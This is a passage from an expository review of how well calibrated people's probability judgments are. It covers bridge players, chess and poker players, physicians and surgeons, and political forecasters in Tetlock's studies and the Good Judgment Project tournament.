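Keren attributed the experts' better calibration to what they learn from play. Keren rejected the explanation that they were simply more cautious, and that they knew no more than the amateurs about which contracts would succeed but had learned not to say 100%. A player who is only more cautious doesn't know how far to lower each estimate. If he lowers his estimates too little, he is still overconfident, and if he lowers them too much, the contracts he puts at 70% may succeed 90% of the time. To get them about right, he needs some idea of how often contracts of each kind fail.

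The experts were right every time they said 100%, which seems to support Keren, but they rarely said it. If all 16 experts judged all 28 deals, they made 448 judgments, of which about 11 (2.5%) were at 100%. Eleven contracts that each had a 78% chance would all succeed about one time in 15, and more often if several of the judgments concerned the same contract. Amateurs who had said 100% only for their safest few contracts might also have been right every time.

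### Why practice taught the experts more

Keren argued that feedback calibrates people only when the items are related, so that one outcome informs the next judgment. People also need practice at judging those items and feedback on the results.

Many bridge deals pose the same few problems, even though there are more than 600 billion possible hands of 13 cards and a player can hardly expect to hold the same one twice. A declarer may need the opponent on her left to hold a missing king, which happens about half the time. On another deal she may need the opponents' five hearts to split three and two, which happens about 68% of the time. If she needs both on the same deal, her chance is about 34%. A player who recognises that two deals with different cards both depend on the position of a king can use what she learned from one to judge the other.

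The amateurs were not well calibrated, which suggests that quick, clear feedback is not enough. They too had played for years, and bridge players know within minutes whether the declarer has made the contract.

The amateurs probably didn't fail for lack of a written record of their forecasts, because the experts are unlikely to have had one either. Bridge players have good reason to think about a contract's chances, since the scoring rewards bidding contracts that are likely enough to succeed. But Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, note that players rarely make such forecasts explicit and never say them aloud before the play is over. If that was true of Keren's experts, they became calibrated without the record of stated probabilities that weather forecasters have. Such a record may help a great deal, but it doesn't seem essential.

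The amateurs may instead have lacked the knowledge to see how deals are related. Wright and colleagues say that whether people can learn to judge probabilities depends partly on how closely the events relate to an underlying model of the subject, as the chance of rain relates to a model of the weather. An expert who goes down in a contract can reconstruct the four hands afterwards and work out whether it was a good bet that lost or a bad bet from the start. An amateur may learn only that she went down, and blame bad luck or a careless card. Both get feedback equally fast, but the expert can learn more from it about the next contract.

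This account is plausible, but Keren's comparison doesn't establish it, and it could easily become circular. If deals count as related only for players who learn from them, the account can explain any result. Researchers could avoid this by measuring separately what players recognise, for example by asking them to sort deals by what has to go right. If the account is correct, amateurs who sort the deals as experts do should also be better calibrated than other amateurs.

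People can also fail to learn because they don't pay attention. Wagenaar and Keren (1985), in *Calibration of probability assessments by professional blackjack dealers*, compared dealers with statistical experts and lay people. The dealers saw thousands of hands every working week, yet Wright and colleagues report that they were no better calibrated than lay people about how often certain types of hand occur. Blackjack hands are very closely related items with immediate results, which should make learning easier. The proposed explanation is that the dealers had no motive to attend to them. This is plausible because a dealer follows fixed rules and gains nothing from knowing the odds, whereas a bridge player who misjudges them loses points.

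Keren's account implies that people should practise on many problems of one kind and get feedback on each, because what they learn from one question in a mixed set rarely helps with the next. It also suggests training people in the kind of judgment they will have to make. Wright and colleagues suggest using what Keren later called structure-modifying techniques, which help people understand why a correction works instead of applying it blindly. An amateur applying a correction blindly might replace every 100% with 78%. That would improve his estimates on average, but he still wouldn't know which of those contracts were nearly certain and which depended on the position of one king.

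### How far the comparison can be trusted

Keren's samples were small, and each group came from a single club. There were also fewer independent outcomes than judgments. If the 16 experts played at four tables, they produced only 112 contracts, and chance alone would typically move the success rate on that many by four or five percentage points. The experts' slight underconfidence could therefore be luck. Luck is less likely to explain the amateurs' bias, though they judged only 24 different deals.

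Using the same deals for both groups was a strength of the design, but the contracts could still differ because two pairs can bid the same cards to different targets. An amateur declarer may also fail in a contract that an expert would make. The amateurs were forecasting the results of amateur play, in which blunders presumably matter more, so the two groups were not forecasting quite the same thing. This doesn't excuse the amateurs' overconfidence, since a player who knows that blunders are common can lower her estimates accordingly.

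The experts were also a self-selected group. Players who misjudge contracts tend to lose, and some of them presumably give up serious competition or never take it up. Those who stayed could have been good judges of probability from the beginning. Keren compared two groups at one time, so the study can't separate learning from selection. To do that, a researcher would have to follow the same players from their early years.

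The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) still lists bridge players among the rare groups of well-calibrated thinkers, without specifying which ones. Krawczyk and Wilamowski repeated the amateur half of Keren's study on a larger scale at four Warsaw tournaments in 2019. They collected 2,318 forecasts from 190 amateurs, who privately wrote down the chance that each contract would succeed before anyone played a card. The players were poorly calibrated at both ends of the scale. About 40% of the contracts they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded, while only about 75% of those they considered certain or almost certain did. The second figure is close to the 78% Keren found.

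Paying players for accuracy made no difference. At two of the tournaments, three players drawn at random each received 100 złoty (about €23) regardless of their forecasts. At the other two, the prize ranged from nothing to 200 złoty depending on the drawn player's Brier score. Krawczyk and Wilamowski suggest that the players' errors reflect the limits of their thinking more than a lack of effort. They acknowledge that the players may already have been trying hard, and a small chance of a modest prize is a weak incentive.

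Wishful thinking doesn't explain the Warsaw results well either. Declarers and their partners want the contract to succeed and defenders want it to fail, yet all of them gave similar forecasts on average, unlike the amateurs in Keren's study. Some of the error may come from inconsistency. If a player's forecasts vary at random around a sensible estimate, many of her highest will be too high and many of her lowest too low. Wright and colleagues note a sizeable literature in which such random error explains much, but not all, of the observed miscalibration.

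The Warsaw study makes it more likely that ordinary tournament players are overconfident about contracts. But it had no expert group, so the evidence that experts are well calibrated still comes only from Keren's 16 players.

### Players' forecasts of their own results

Feedback has helped less when players predict their own results. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, asked members of a competitive bridge club to predict their results before each session over two months. The players knew how good they were relative to one another and remembered their past results without bias. After every session, they also learned how accurate their predictions had been. They still kept predicting better results than they got, and the weaker players overestimated the most.

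This is hard to reconcile with the idea that related items, practice and feedback are sufficient for good calibration. One evening's bridge at a club resembles the next, and the players knew the relevant facts. Simons suggests that people may be irrationally optimistic, knowing their average but still expecting to do better this time. He also cites work on football fans who overrated their team's chances each week despite seeing it lose. The players predicted scores rather than giving probabilities, so the finding doesn't directly contradict Keren's, but it suggests that people may fail to use what they have learned when they care about the answer.

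Chess gives players even better feedback about themselves. Tournament players have a public Elo rating, which rises when they win and falls when they lose, by amounts that depend on the opponent's rating. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, with an average of nearly 19 years of tournament experience. On average, they put their true ability 89 points above their rating. A player who was 89 rating points stronger than her opponent would be expected to score about 63% against that opponent, counting a draw as half a win.

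A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed, so the lag between a player's improvement and their rating probably explains few of these claims. The weakest players overrated themselves most. As in Keren's study, only the top players were well calibrated, though the others had received the same kind of feedback for years.

Paying for accuracy doesn't remove this bias. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked players at two poker tournaments in California and one chess tournament in Portugal to predict their rank, and paid them more for closer predictions. Poker players placed themselves 7 to 10 percentiles too high and chess players 6 to 7. The poker players' predictions were no better than random guesses. The chess players did better than chance, but would have predicted more accurately if they had made full use of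 what they knew about their opponents, whose ratings the organisers had posted at the entrance.

### Odds in poker and racing

Poker players do much better when the question is about the cards. In *Probability estimation in poker*, Liley and Rakow (2010) asked 69 moderately experienced players to estimate the chance that a hand would turn out to be the best at the table, using the limited information players have early on. The exact probability is too complex to work out in one's head, and several of the usual conditions for good calibration were missing. The estimates were still generally accurate, and for more than five-sixths of the players they correlated above 0.8 with the true probabilities.

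A high correlation alone would not show calibration, and the players' estimates were slightly too high, mainly when the true chance was below 70%. They gave a little too much weight to their own two cards and too little to the number of opponents. Even so, players with only moderate experience came close to the true odds, so people don't always need expert training to judge chances in a card game reasonably well.

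Horse racing appears on many lists of well-calibrated professions and pastimes. *Bettors' Use of Dynamic Information*, for example, cites bettors' excellent calibration as a sign that poor calibration in laboratories may be partly due to artificial tasks. But some of the racing research infers probabilities from bets. *An Assessment of the Quality of Subjective Probability Judgements* analysed betting on 19,396 horses in the British pool market, where the odds on a horse depend on its share of all the money staked. If horses with 20% of the money win 20% of the time, the betting public as a whole is calibrated. The odds could still be accurate if half the bettors were far too sure of a horse and the other half far too doubtful.

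## Physicians

Doctors share many of the advantages of weather forecasters and expert bridge players. Diseases cause symptoms that serve as real cues, and a doctor may see similar complaints for decades. Larrick and Feiler class medical problems, like the weather, as predictable, because a limited set of cues allows an accurate diagnosis. Yet Shanteau lists physicians among both the good and the poor experts. Their calibration also varies by disease, with probability estimates that are close to the truth for some and several times too high for others.

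### Estimating the chance of a disease

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981, reprinted 2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia. Dawson (1995), in *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*, reports that when these physicians put the probability at 90%, only 20% of the patients had pneumonia.

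These physicians' estimates reflected how informative the different symptoms were, and they appeared to use base rates correctly. They resembled Judge B, the forecaster who could tell wet days from dry ones but gave probabilities that were too extreme. Dawson notes that two years later the same pair reported that physicians diagnosing pneumonia used abnormal findings but not normal ones. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, but it would help explain the overestimates, because if a fever raises the estimate and a normal temperature doesn't lower it, the estimates will be too high on average.

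Dawson's review covers several other medical judgments. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a patient who has the disease (or dies) received a higher estimate than one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect sorting would score 1.

| What doctors estimated | Discrimination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Strep throat in adults | 0.67 | Average estimate 62%, actual rate 8% |
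| Pneumonia in outpatients | 0.73 | Poor |
| Heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain | 0.87 | Generally good, but too high between 30% and 70% |
| Death in intensive care | 0.83 to 0.90 | Variable |
| Death of seriously ill patients within two or six months | 0.78 | Generally too high |

The strep throat estimates came from experienced physicians, but they were less accurate than an estimate of 50% for every patient, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25. The physicians' average error was 0.54, and an average squared error can't be smaller than the square of the average error, so their Brier score was at least 0.29. An estimate of 8% for every patient would have scored about 0.07.

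### Confidence in a diagnosis

Doctors can also be too confident in their diagnoses. Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case came in four stages, starting with the patient's history and ending with the definitive test results. After each stage, the internists listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

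The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If a rating of 7.2 means 72% confidence, they were about 17 points too confident on the easier cases and 58 points too confident on the harder ones. These gaps are rough because the internists gave ratings, not probabilities. The more confident internists asked for fewer additional tests.

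Hardeep Singh, one of Meyer's co-authors, says in *Bold and Wrong* that the physicians' certainty about the extremely hard cases should have been really low. To be less certain, they would have had to recognise which cases were hard, and a hard case may look like an easy case of a different disease. Also, if researchers choose cases that doctors tend to get wrong, even a doctor whose confidence is about right over a year of ordinary patients will look overconfident. The study included only two hard cases, so it is better evidence that confidence gives little warning of a deceptive case than that internists are greatly overconfident in ordinary practice.

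A more recent study used many more cases and a confidence scale that can be compared directly with the success rate. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, showed 50 photographs of biopsy-confirmed skin conditions to nearly 70 medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists. Participants chose one of three diagnoses for each photograph and rated their confidence from 33%, the chance of guessing correctly, to 100%.

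The dermatologists' average confidence exceeded their success rate by 6.3 percentage points. The gap was 5.5 points for residents and 14.8 for students. Students were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, while dermatologists and residents were somewhat more confident when they were right. Specialty training therefore seems to improve calibration, although years of practice afterward brought no clear further gain. The groups were small, and the participants had no patient history, so their calibration in a clinic could be better or worse.

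The dermatologists were right about 80% of the time when they answered fastest and 50% of the time when they answered slowest. This somewhat supports trusting a specialist's immediate recognition of a condition, but the slow answers were probably to harder pictures, and answering those faster might not have helped.

Ten of the photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants identified it 62.8% of the time, with an average confidence of 69.2%. In 12.1% of these judgments, they missed the melanoma and recommended doing nothing. A real patient given that advice would go home without a biopsy, and the doctor might never learn of the mistake.

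### Feedback that doctors never receive

Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients with a cough. She orders an X-ray for the 40 she suspects of having pneumonia, and 20 of them have it. Of the 60 she sends home, 15 have it too. She has caught 20 of 35 cases, or 57%, but she doesn't know about the 15 she missed, so she seems to have a perfect record.

Like the manager who never learns how rejected applicants would have done, she could be perfectly calibrated about the 40 and badly wrong about the other 60, a quarter of whom were ill. Some of those who were ill will recover on their own, and others will see a different doctor. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) note in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* that doctors often take a lack of feedback as a sign that they were right.

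Larrick and Feiler add that the patients who do come back are a biased sample, which may give doctors a false idea of how well their first treatment worked. Doctors can't easily fix this by testing everyone. Dawson points out that the definitive test is often too costly, impractical or ethically hard to justify, as when diagnosing pneumonia in patients with a cough.

Selective testing explains underestimates better than it explains the overestimates in the pneumonia study. A doctor who X-rays every patient she thinks has a 90% chance of pneumonia should notice that four in five X-rays are clear. She could miss this if she keeps no count, or if she is so sure that she prescribes antibiotics without an X-ray. Most of the patients she treats without an X-ray will get better, including those who only had a virus, and the antibiotics will seem to have worked.

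### Predictions that change the outcome

Surgeons get more complete feedback on deaths, because they can usually find out whether a patient died within a month of an operation. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies covering 33,657 patients. "Gestalt" means the surgeon's own overall assessment, without a scoring formula. In six of the studies, the average predicted risk of death from an operation could be compared with the actual death rate. Surgeons overestimated the risk in five of them, by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2. The exception used written descriptions of only 30 patients.

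The surgeons were still reasonably good at telling which patients were at greater risk, with discrimination between 0.70 and 0.90. Experience may have reduced their bias a little. In Gwilym and colleagues' study of leg amputations, consultants overestimated deaths within 30 days by a factor of 1.8 and trainees by a factor of 2.2.

Surgeons' predictions are hard to check partly because surgeons act on them. A surgeon who thinks a patient has a 10% chance of dying may choose a less demanding operation or arrange closer monitoring afterwards. If 5% of such patients die, the precautions may have halved a risk that was 10%, or the risk may have been 5% from the start. Her records would look the same either way, so she can't tell from them whether to lower her estimates. This doesn't fully excuse the overestimates, because a surgeon who knows what precautions she will take can allow for them in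 her prediction.

The scoring formulas also overestimated deaths in four of the five studies for which Yang and colleagues give a single comparable figure. This may be because the formulas rely on data from earlier patients and surgery has since become safer. Some of the surgeons' error could have the same cause, if they learned the risks when more patients died.

A physician can also cause the outcome he predicts. Hogarth describes one who spread typhoid by feeling patients' tongues and took each new case as confirmation of his diagnosis. A calibration curve would not have exposed this mistake. If he gave patients an 80% chance of typhoid and 80% of them developed it, he was perfectly calibrated. To discover the mistake, someone would have had to compare his patients with similar patients whose tongues he had not touched.

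Doctors in intensive care may face a less obvious version of this problem. If they withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, the patient is likely to die even if continued treatment would have worked. Some of their apparent skill at predicting deaths could come from such decisions, and it would be impossible to tell how much from the outcomes alone.

### Whether the numbers express belief

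Doctors may also give high probabilities out of caution. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (2024) discusses a survey by Morgan and colleagues in which 553 medical practitioners overestimated the chance of disease in four scenarios, before and after learning a test result. It suggests that the practitioners may have factored the consequences of a mistake into their answers. If missing a disease is worse than treating a healthy person, a doctor may say 60% when she believes 30%, to convey that the patient needs attention.

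The paper offers this as a hypothesis, but some evidence supports it. Dawson cites work by Wallsten and by Poses in which the undesirability of a diagnosis or outcome inflated medical estimates of its probability. Inflated estimates do not necessarily lead to bad treatment. A doctor who doubles every probability but also doubles the probability at which she prescribes antibiotics will treat the same patients.

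Doctors seem to differ widely in how sure they must be before acting on a diagnosis. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski reports that most physicians acted as though a patient had pneumonia once their estimate of its probability passed a certain point, but that this point varied greatly between physicians. He concluded that they were treating patients inconsistently. Some of the variation could instead come from physicians using the same numbers to mean different things. Comparing how they treated similar patients would help settle this.

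Caution is unlikely to explain all the overestimates. Missing a heart attack is usually far more dangerous than missing strep throat, so caution should inflate estimates of heart attacks more. Dawson's review shows the opposite, with fairly good calibration for heart attacks and very poor calibration for strep throat. Caution also doesn't explain Meyer's results well, because the internists were rating their confidence in their own diagnoses, and a doctor worried about missing something would have reason to report less confidence.

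Doctors' predictions are also sometimes too hopeful. *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index* (2026) looked at 357 patients with advanced cancer, of whom 113 died in hospital. Doctors had predicted that 61% of those 113 would live for more than three weeks, but half of the 113 died within about nine days. More experienced doctors made errors of about the same size. The 61% exaggerates the doctors' optimism because it covers only patients who died in hospital, and even perfectly calibrated predictions look too hopeful if one checks only the patients who died.

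### Clinical tasks with better feedback

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied neonatal nurses who recognised infections before the blood tests came back positive. These nurses had much better conditions for learning. They watched the same infants for hours at a time, including those they weren't worried about, and soon found out which were ill. But Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed the nurses about particular incidents and didn't collect probabilities for every infant. The interviews are evidence that the nurses had learned real cues. They don't establish calibration, because they can't show how many healthy infants the nurses had also felt sure were infected.

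Emergency doctors get better feedback on some judgments than on others. Larrick and Feiler use them as an example of people in a wicked environment, where feedback is misleading. The doctors see the immediate result of their decisions but often not the long-term one, which also depends on later treatment and on what the patient does. Their estimates of heart attacks were nevertheless mostly well calibrated. A likely reason is that patients with suspicious chest pain usually get further tests, and the results arrive while the doctor still remembers the case.

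More recent work supports the view that emergency staff are skilled at short-term prediction. *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty and comparing to gestalt* (2025) covered 774 emergency patients. Doctors' and nurses' impressions of who would become critically ill within three days had discrimination of 0.83 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 for the scoring systems. Predictions of death within 28 days, from both staff and scoring systems, were poorly calibrated and much too low. The fact that staff are less likely to hear about those deaths can't fully explain their error, because the scoring systems made the same one.

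In *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (2026), clinical judgment had a lower Brier score than any of the scoring systems. Clinical judgment and the scoring systems were all well calibrated, which would be expected if the researchers used statistical models to turn each rating into a risk, because such models can correct bias in the original judgments. Doctors also partly controlled the outcome, since a patient who looks very ill to the staff may go to intensive care for that reason.

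### Supplying the missing feedback

If poor feedback causes miscalibration, better feedback should reduce it. Staal and colleagues tested this most directly, by randomly assigning Dutch medical interns to three groups. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible diagnoses. One group received no feedback, another learned after each X-ray whether the diagnosis was right, and the third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation. In the second part, every group diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback, and 116 interns completed both parts.

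| | No feedback | Told whether they were right | Given the answer and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence (0 to 10) | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy (R²) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

R² runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the interns' average confidence followed their average accuracy. Feedback raised R², but a high R² does not guarantee good calibration. If every intern were exactly 30 points too confident, R² would be 1.

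The averages are more informative. If we treat the confidence ratings as percentages, the interns without feedback were about 8 points overconfident. Those told only whether they were right were about 1 point underconfident, and those who also saw explanations were about 4 points underconfident. The overconfidence disappeared because interns who got feedback became much better at reading X-rays, while their confidence rose by less. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether these interns also became better at judging their own accuracy.

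Feedback did not improve R² on the difficult X-rays, where it stayed at 0.01 or 0.02. The test included only two such X-rays, but the result agrees with earlier studies cited by Staal and colleagues, in which feedback helped with easy cases but not difficult ones. The test came immediately after the training, so it can't show whether the benefit would last. The participants were interns starting their clinical work, while the pneumonia and strep throat estimates came from practising physicians.

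Some evidence suggests that information about base rates helps practising doctors estimate probabilities. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis* reports interviews with 25 intensive care doctors about a rare type of pneumonia in patients with weakened immune systems. Before seeing the study's results, the doctors typically overestimated how common the disease was by 16 percentage points and its probability after a PCR test by 22 points. Afterwards, they typically overestimated the first by 2 points and underestimated the second by 3. The five doctors who counted as experts on the disease also overestimated at first and then improved.

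The study apparently had no comparison group, and the doctors had just seen figures that answered the questions, so they may have been repeating what they had read. Nobody tested whether their estimates for their own patients improved. A stronger test would ask practising doctors for probabilities on real patients, give every patient the definitive test, and show half of the doctors their own calibration curves. If those doctors then gave better probabilities for new patients without becoming better at telling who was ill, the feedback would have improved their calibration and not just their medical knowledge.

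## Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Kahneman and Klein classed long-term political forecasting as a zero-validity environment. Wars and revolutions are rare, no two are much alike, and people who forecast them may wait years to learn whether they were right. If good calibration requires regular events and quick, clear feedback, political forecasters should be poorly calibrated. In a study that ran from 1984 to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock did find that political experts were overconfident. But in a tournament that began in 2011, he, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues found volunteers whose average confidence came within about two percentage points of their accuracy.

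### Tetlock's study of experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people who analysed politics or economics for a living, including professors, journalists and government officials. The questions covered topics such as leadership changes, policy changes and economic growth, mostly over the next one to five years. The experts answered questions inside and outside their fields, and gave probabilities from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

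Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was over 20 points for long-term forecasts in an expert's own field, but only about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside it. Knowing a country well may have helped experts build a convincing story about its future without making that story more likely to come true.

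Tetlock also compared styles of thinking, using Isaiah Berlin's labels. "Hedgehogs" explained most events through one big theory, while "foxes" drew on many ideas and were quicker to doubt them. Foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Hedgehogs did worst on long-term forecasts in their own fields, where they had the most facts to fit into their theory. The experts with the highest media profiles were especially inaccurate, perhaps because journalists prefer people who sound sure.

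When forecasts failed, many experts kept their theories and explained the failure away by saying that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power argued that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Experts whose forecasts came true were much less willing to say that they had nearly been wrong. Someone who considers near misses mainly when a forecast fails learns little even from a clear outcome.

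The experts in Tetlock's earlier study struggled to beat people from other fields and simple rules based on past frequencies. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject the common claim that the study proved experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The study also did not show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, because it had no results at that range. It therefore supports Kahneman and Klein's view of long-term political forecasting less strongly than it first appears to.

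### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Mellers and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years.

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and did not select them for knowledge of the topics. IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Most were yes-or-no questions, while others had three to five possible answers or asked what would happen if some other event came first. Each had a deadline and a clear test for settling the answer. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers,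 Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the average question stayed open for 102 days in the first two years. IARPA tried to leave out events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed, and most spent several hours a week on research. The results therefore reflect considered judgment more than first impressions.

The project used Brier's original score, which adds up the squared errors for all possible answers. On a yes-or-no question this is twice the score calculated earlier for Judges A and B, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2. The project published rankings and averaged each forecaster's score over the days a question was open. Forecasters received a few hundred dollars a year for taking part, but nothing extra for being right.

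### Training, teams and superforecasters

Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Differences between these groups are therefore good evidence of how training and teamwork affect forecasts.

The training took an hour or less. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where these existed, and beware of biases such as overconfidence. They also took a short test in which they stated their confidence in their answers and then saw how accurate they had been.

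In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared trained and untrained forecasters over four years. The trained group's average Brier score was 6% to 12% better every year. In the second year, it was 0.34, compared with 0.39 for the untrained group. Moore and colleagues looked at overconfidence separately, using three years of forecasts. They measured each forecaster's confidence as the probability the forecaster gave to the answer they considered most likely.

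| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mainly made people less confident, while teamwork mainly made them more accurate. The effect of training did not fade over the nine-month forecasting year, which is surprising for such a short lesson. Within the groups, the standard deviation of individual overconfidence still ranged from 7 to 13 points. Luck explains much of this variation, because the average forecaster answered only 65 questions, and with so few, a perfectly calibrated person would typically appear about 6 points too confident or too cautious.

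Team members discussed questions on a website but did not have to agree on a forecast. In the first year, the project had some people work alone but let them see others' forecasts. They were more accurate than people who worked alone without seeing any forecasts, but less accurate than teams. Exchanging news and arguments therefore seems to have helped more than seeing other people's forecasts, although the teams had also received advice on criticising one another's reasoning.

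After the first year, the project picked the five most accurate forecasters from each of 12 experimental groups, about 2% of all forecasters. It called these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin, with better calibration and better resolution. If their first-year success had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. The project repeated the selection, and Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that the superforecasters avoided this decline two years in a row.

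Luck must have affected the first-year ranking, so the superforecasters probably improved as well. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. All 60 joined the elite teams, and no comparable top performers stayed in ordinary ones, so it is impossible to say how much of their later success came from ability, from their teammates, or from the extra effort that the title of superforecaster may have inspired. Ability clearly mattered to some extent. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that forecasting skill was consistent over two years among 743 participants, and that those with more cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to be more accurate.

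### How well calibrated the forecasters were

Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people, excluding superforecasters. The forecasters' average confidence was 65.4% and they were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. Their confidence closely matched their accuracy except near the top of the confidence scale.

In Moore's study, outcomes to which these forecasters gave 95% happened 90% of the time, and those to which they gave 100% happened 84% of the time. The figure of about 85% that is sometimes reported for 95% forecasts is therefore much closer to the result for 100% forecasts. The 16-point gap at 100% is compatible with the small average gap of 2.1 points because only 7.8% of forecasts were that extreme. Those forecasts add about 1.2 points to the average, more than half of the total.

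As with the amateur bridge players, much of the miscalibration came from claims of certainty. In the first two years, forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

The half a million forecasts cover only 344 questions, so one surprising event could make thousands of them wrong together. With different questions, the average gap could easily have been a point or two larger or smaller, so the forecasters may have been perfectly calibrated or twice as overconfident as they appeared. The comparison between trained and untrained groups is more reliable because both answered the same questions.

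The calibration curve is better evidence of the tournament forecasters' calibration than their Brier scores, which also depend on how predictable the events are. Moore and colleagues liken the forecasters to meteorologists, whose average Brier score for next-day rain was 0.13, against 0.14 for the forecasters in the last week of a question. Many political questions are nearly settled a week before the deadline, so this comparison is weak evidence about calibration.

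Forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated on it. In the second year, forecasters on average placed themselves below the middle of the group in expertise but were still slightly too sure of their forecasts. Moore and Healy call the first error underplacement and the second overprecision.

Averages of many people's forecasts tend instead to be too cautious. If several people each put an event at 66% for different reasons, their combined evidence supports a higher figure. The project therefore moved its averages closer to 0% or 100%, a technique Tetlock described in a 2015 talk reported by the Long Now Foundation.

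### Why the volunteers did better than the experts

Even the untrained volunteers who worked alone were 4.3 points overconfident, compared with 12 points for Tetlock's experts. Training and teamwork together reduced the volunteers' overconfidence by 3.6 points. If the two studies' figures are comparable, these randomised treatments account for about a third of the difference between the experts and the trained teams, and other, non-randomised differences between the studies account for the rest.

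One difference between the tournament and Tetlock's study is the forecasting horizon, which was usually months in the tournament and often years in the study. Tetlock's data suggest that this mattered a great deal, because his experts were only about 3 points overconfident on short-term questions outside their fields, even without the prompt scores that the volunteers received. The topics may also have helped, since people who forecast outside their field have no favourite theory to defend and no reputation at stake. The volunteers were in much the same position.

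The questions were also more precise. Tetlock and his colleagues want questions to pass a "clairvoyance test", in which someone who could see the future could answer without asking what the question meant, because precise questions leave forecasters less room for excuses. Forecasters also had to divide 100% among all the possible answers on the project's website, which earlier research had found to reduce overconfidence. Every forecaster had these advantages, so the project could not measure their effect.

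The same is true of feedback, since everyone saw their scores. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that regular feedback was important, but their data provide little evidence for this. The forecasters were already well calibrated in the first month, before they could have learned much from their scores, with confidence of 59.0% and accuracy of 57.0%. The gap was smaller in the last month of the third year, at 76.4% and 76.1%, but the questions had changed by then. People with three years' experience were no better calibrated than newcomers. Chang and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from a previous year's participation alone. In the third year, untrained veterans scored slightly worse than untrained newcomers, 0.36 against 0.33.

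Feedback could still have helped in ways these comparisons miss. People who know they will be scored may be careful from the first day, and regular scores may have kept the training from wearing off. To test this, the project would have had to withhold scores from a random half of the forecasters.

Selection is another possible cause. The volunteers were unusually well educated and interested enough in forecasting to spend hours on it for little money. Age and education predicted performance only weakly within the group, but comparing volunteers with each other would not show how they differ from people who don't volunteer for such a tournament.

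### Longer horizons

The tournament shows that political forecasts quickly lose accuracy within a few months. Mellers and colleagues compared second-year Brier scores at different points while questions were open, using only questions open for at least a month.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
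| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

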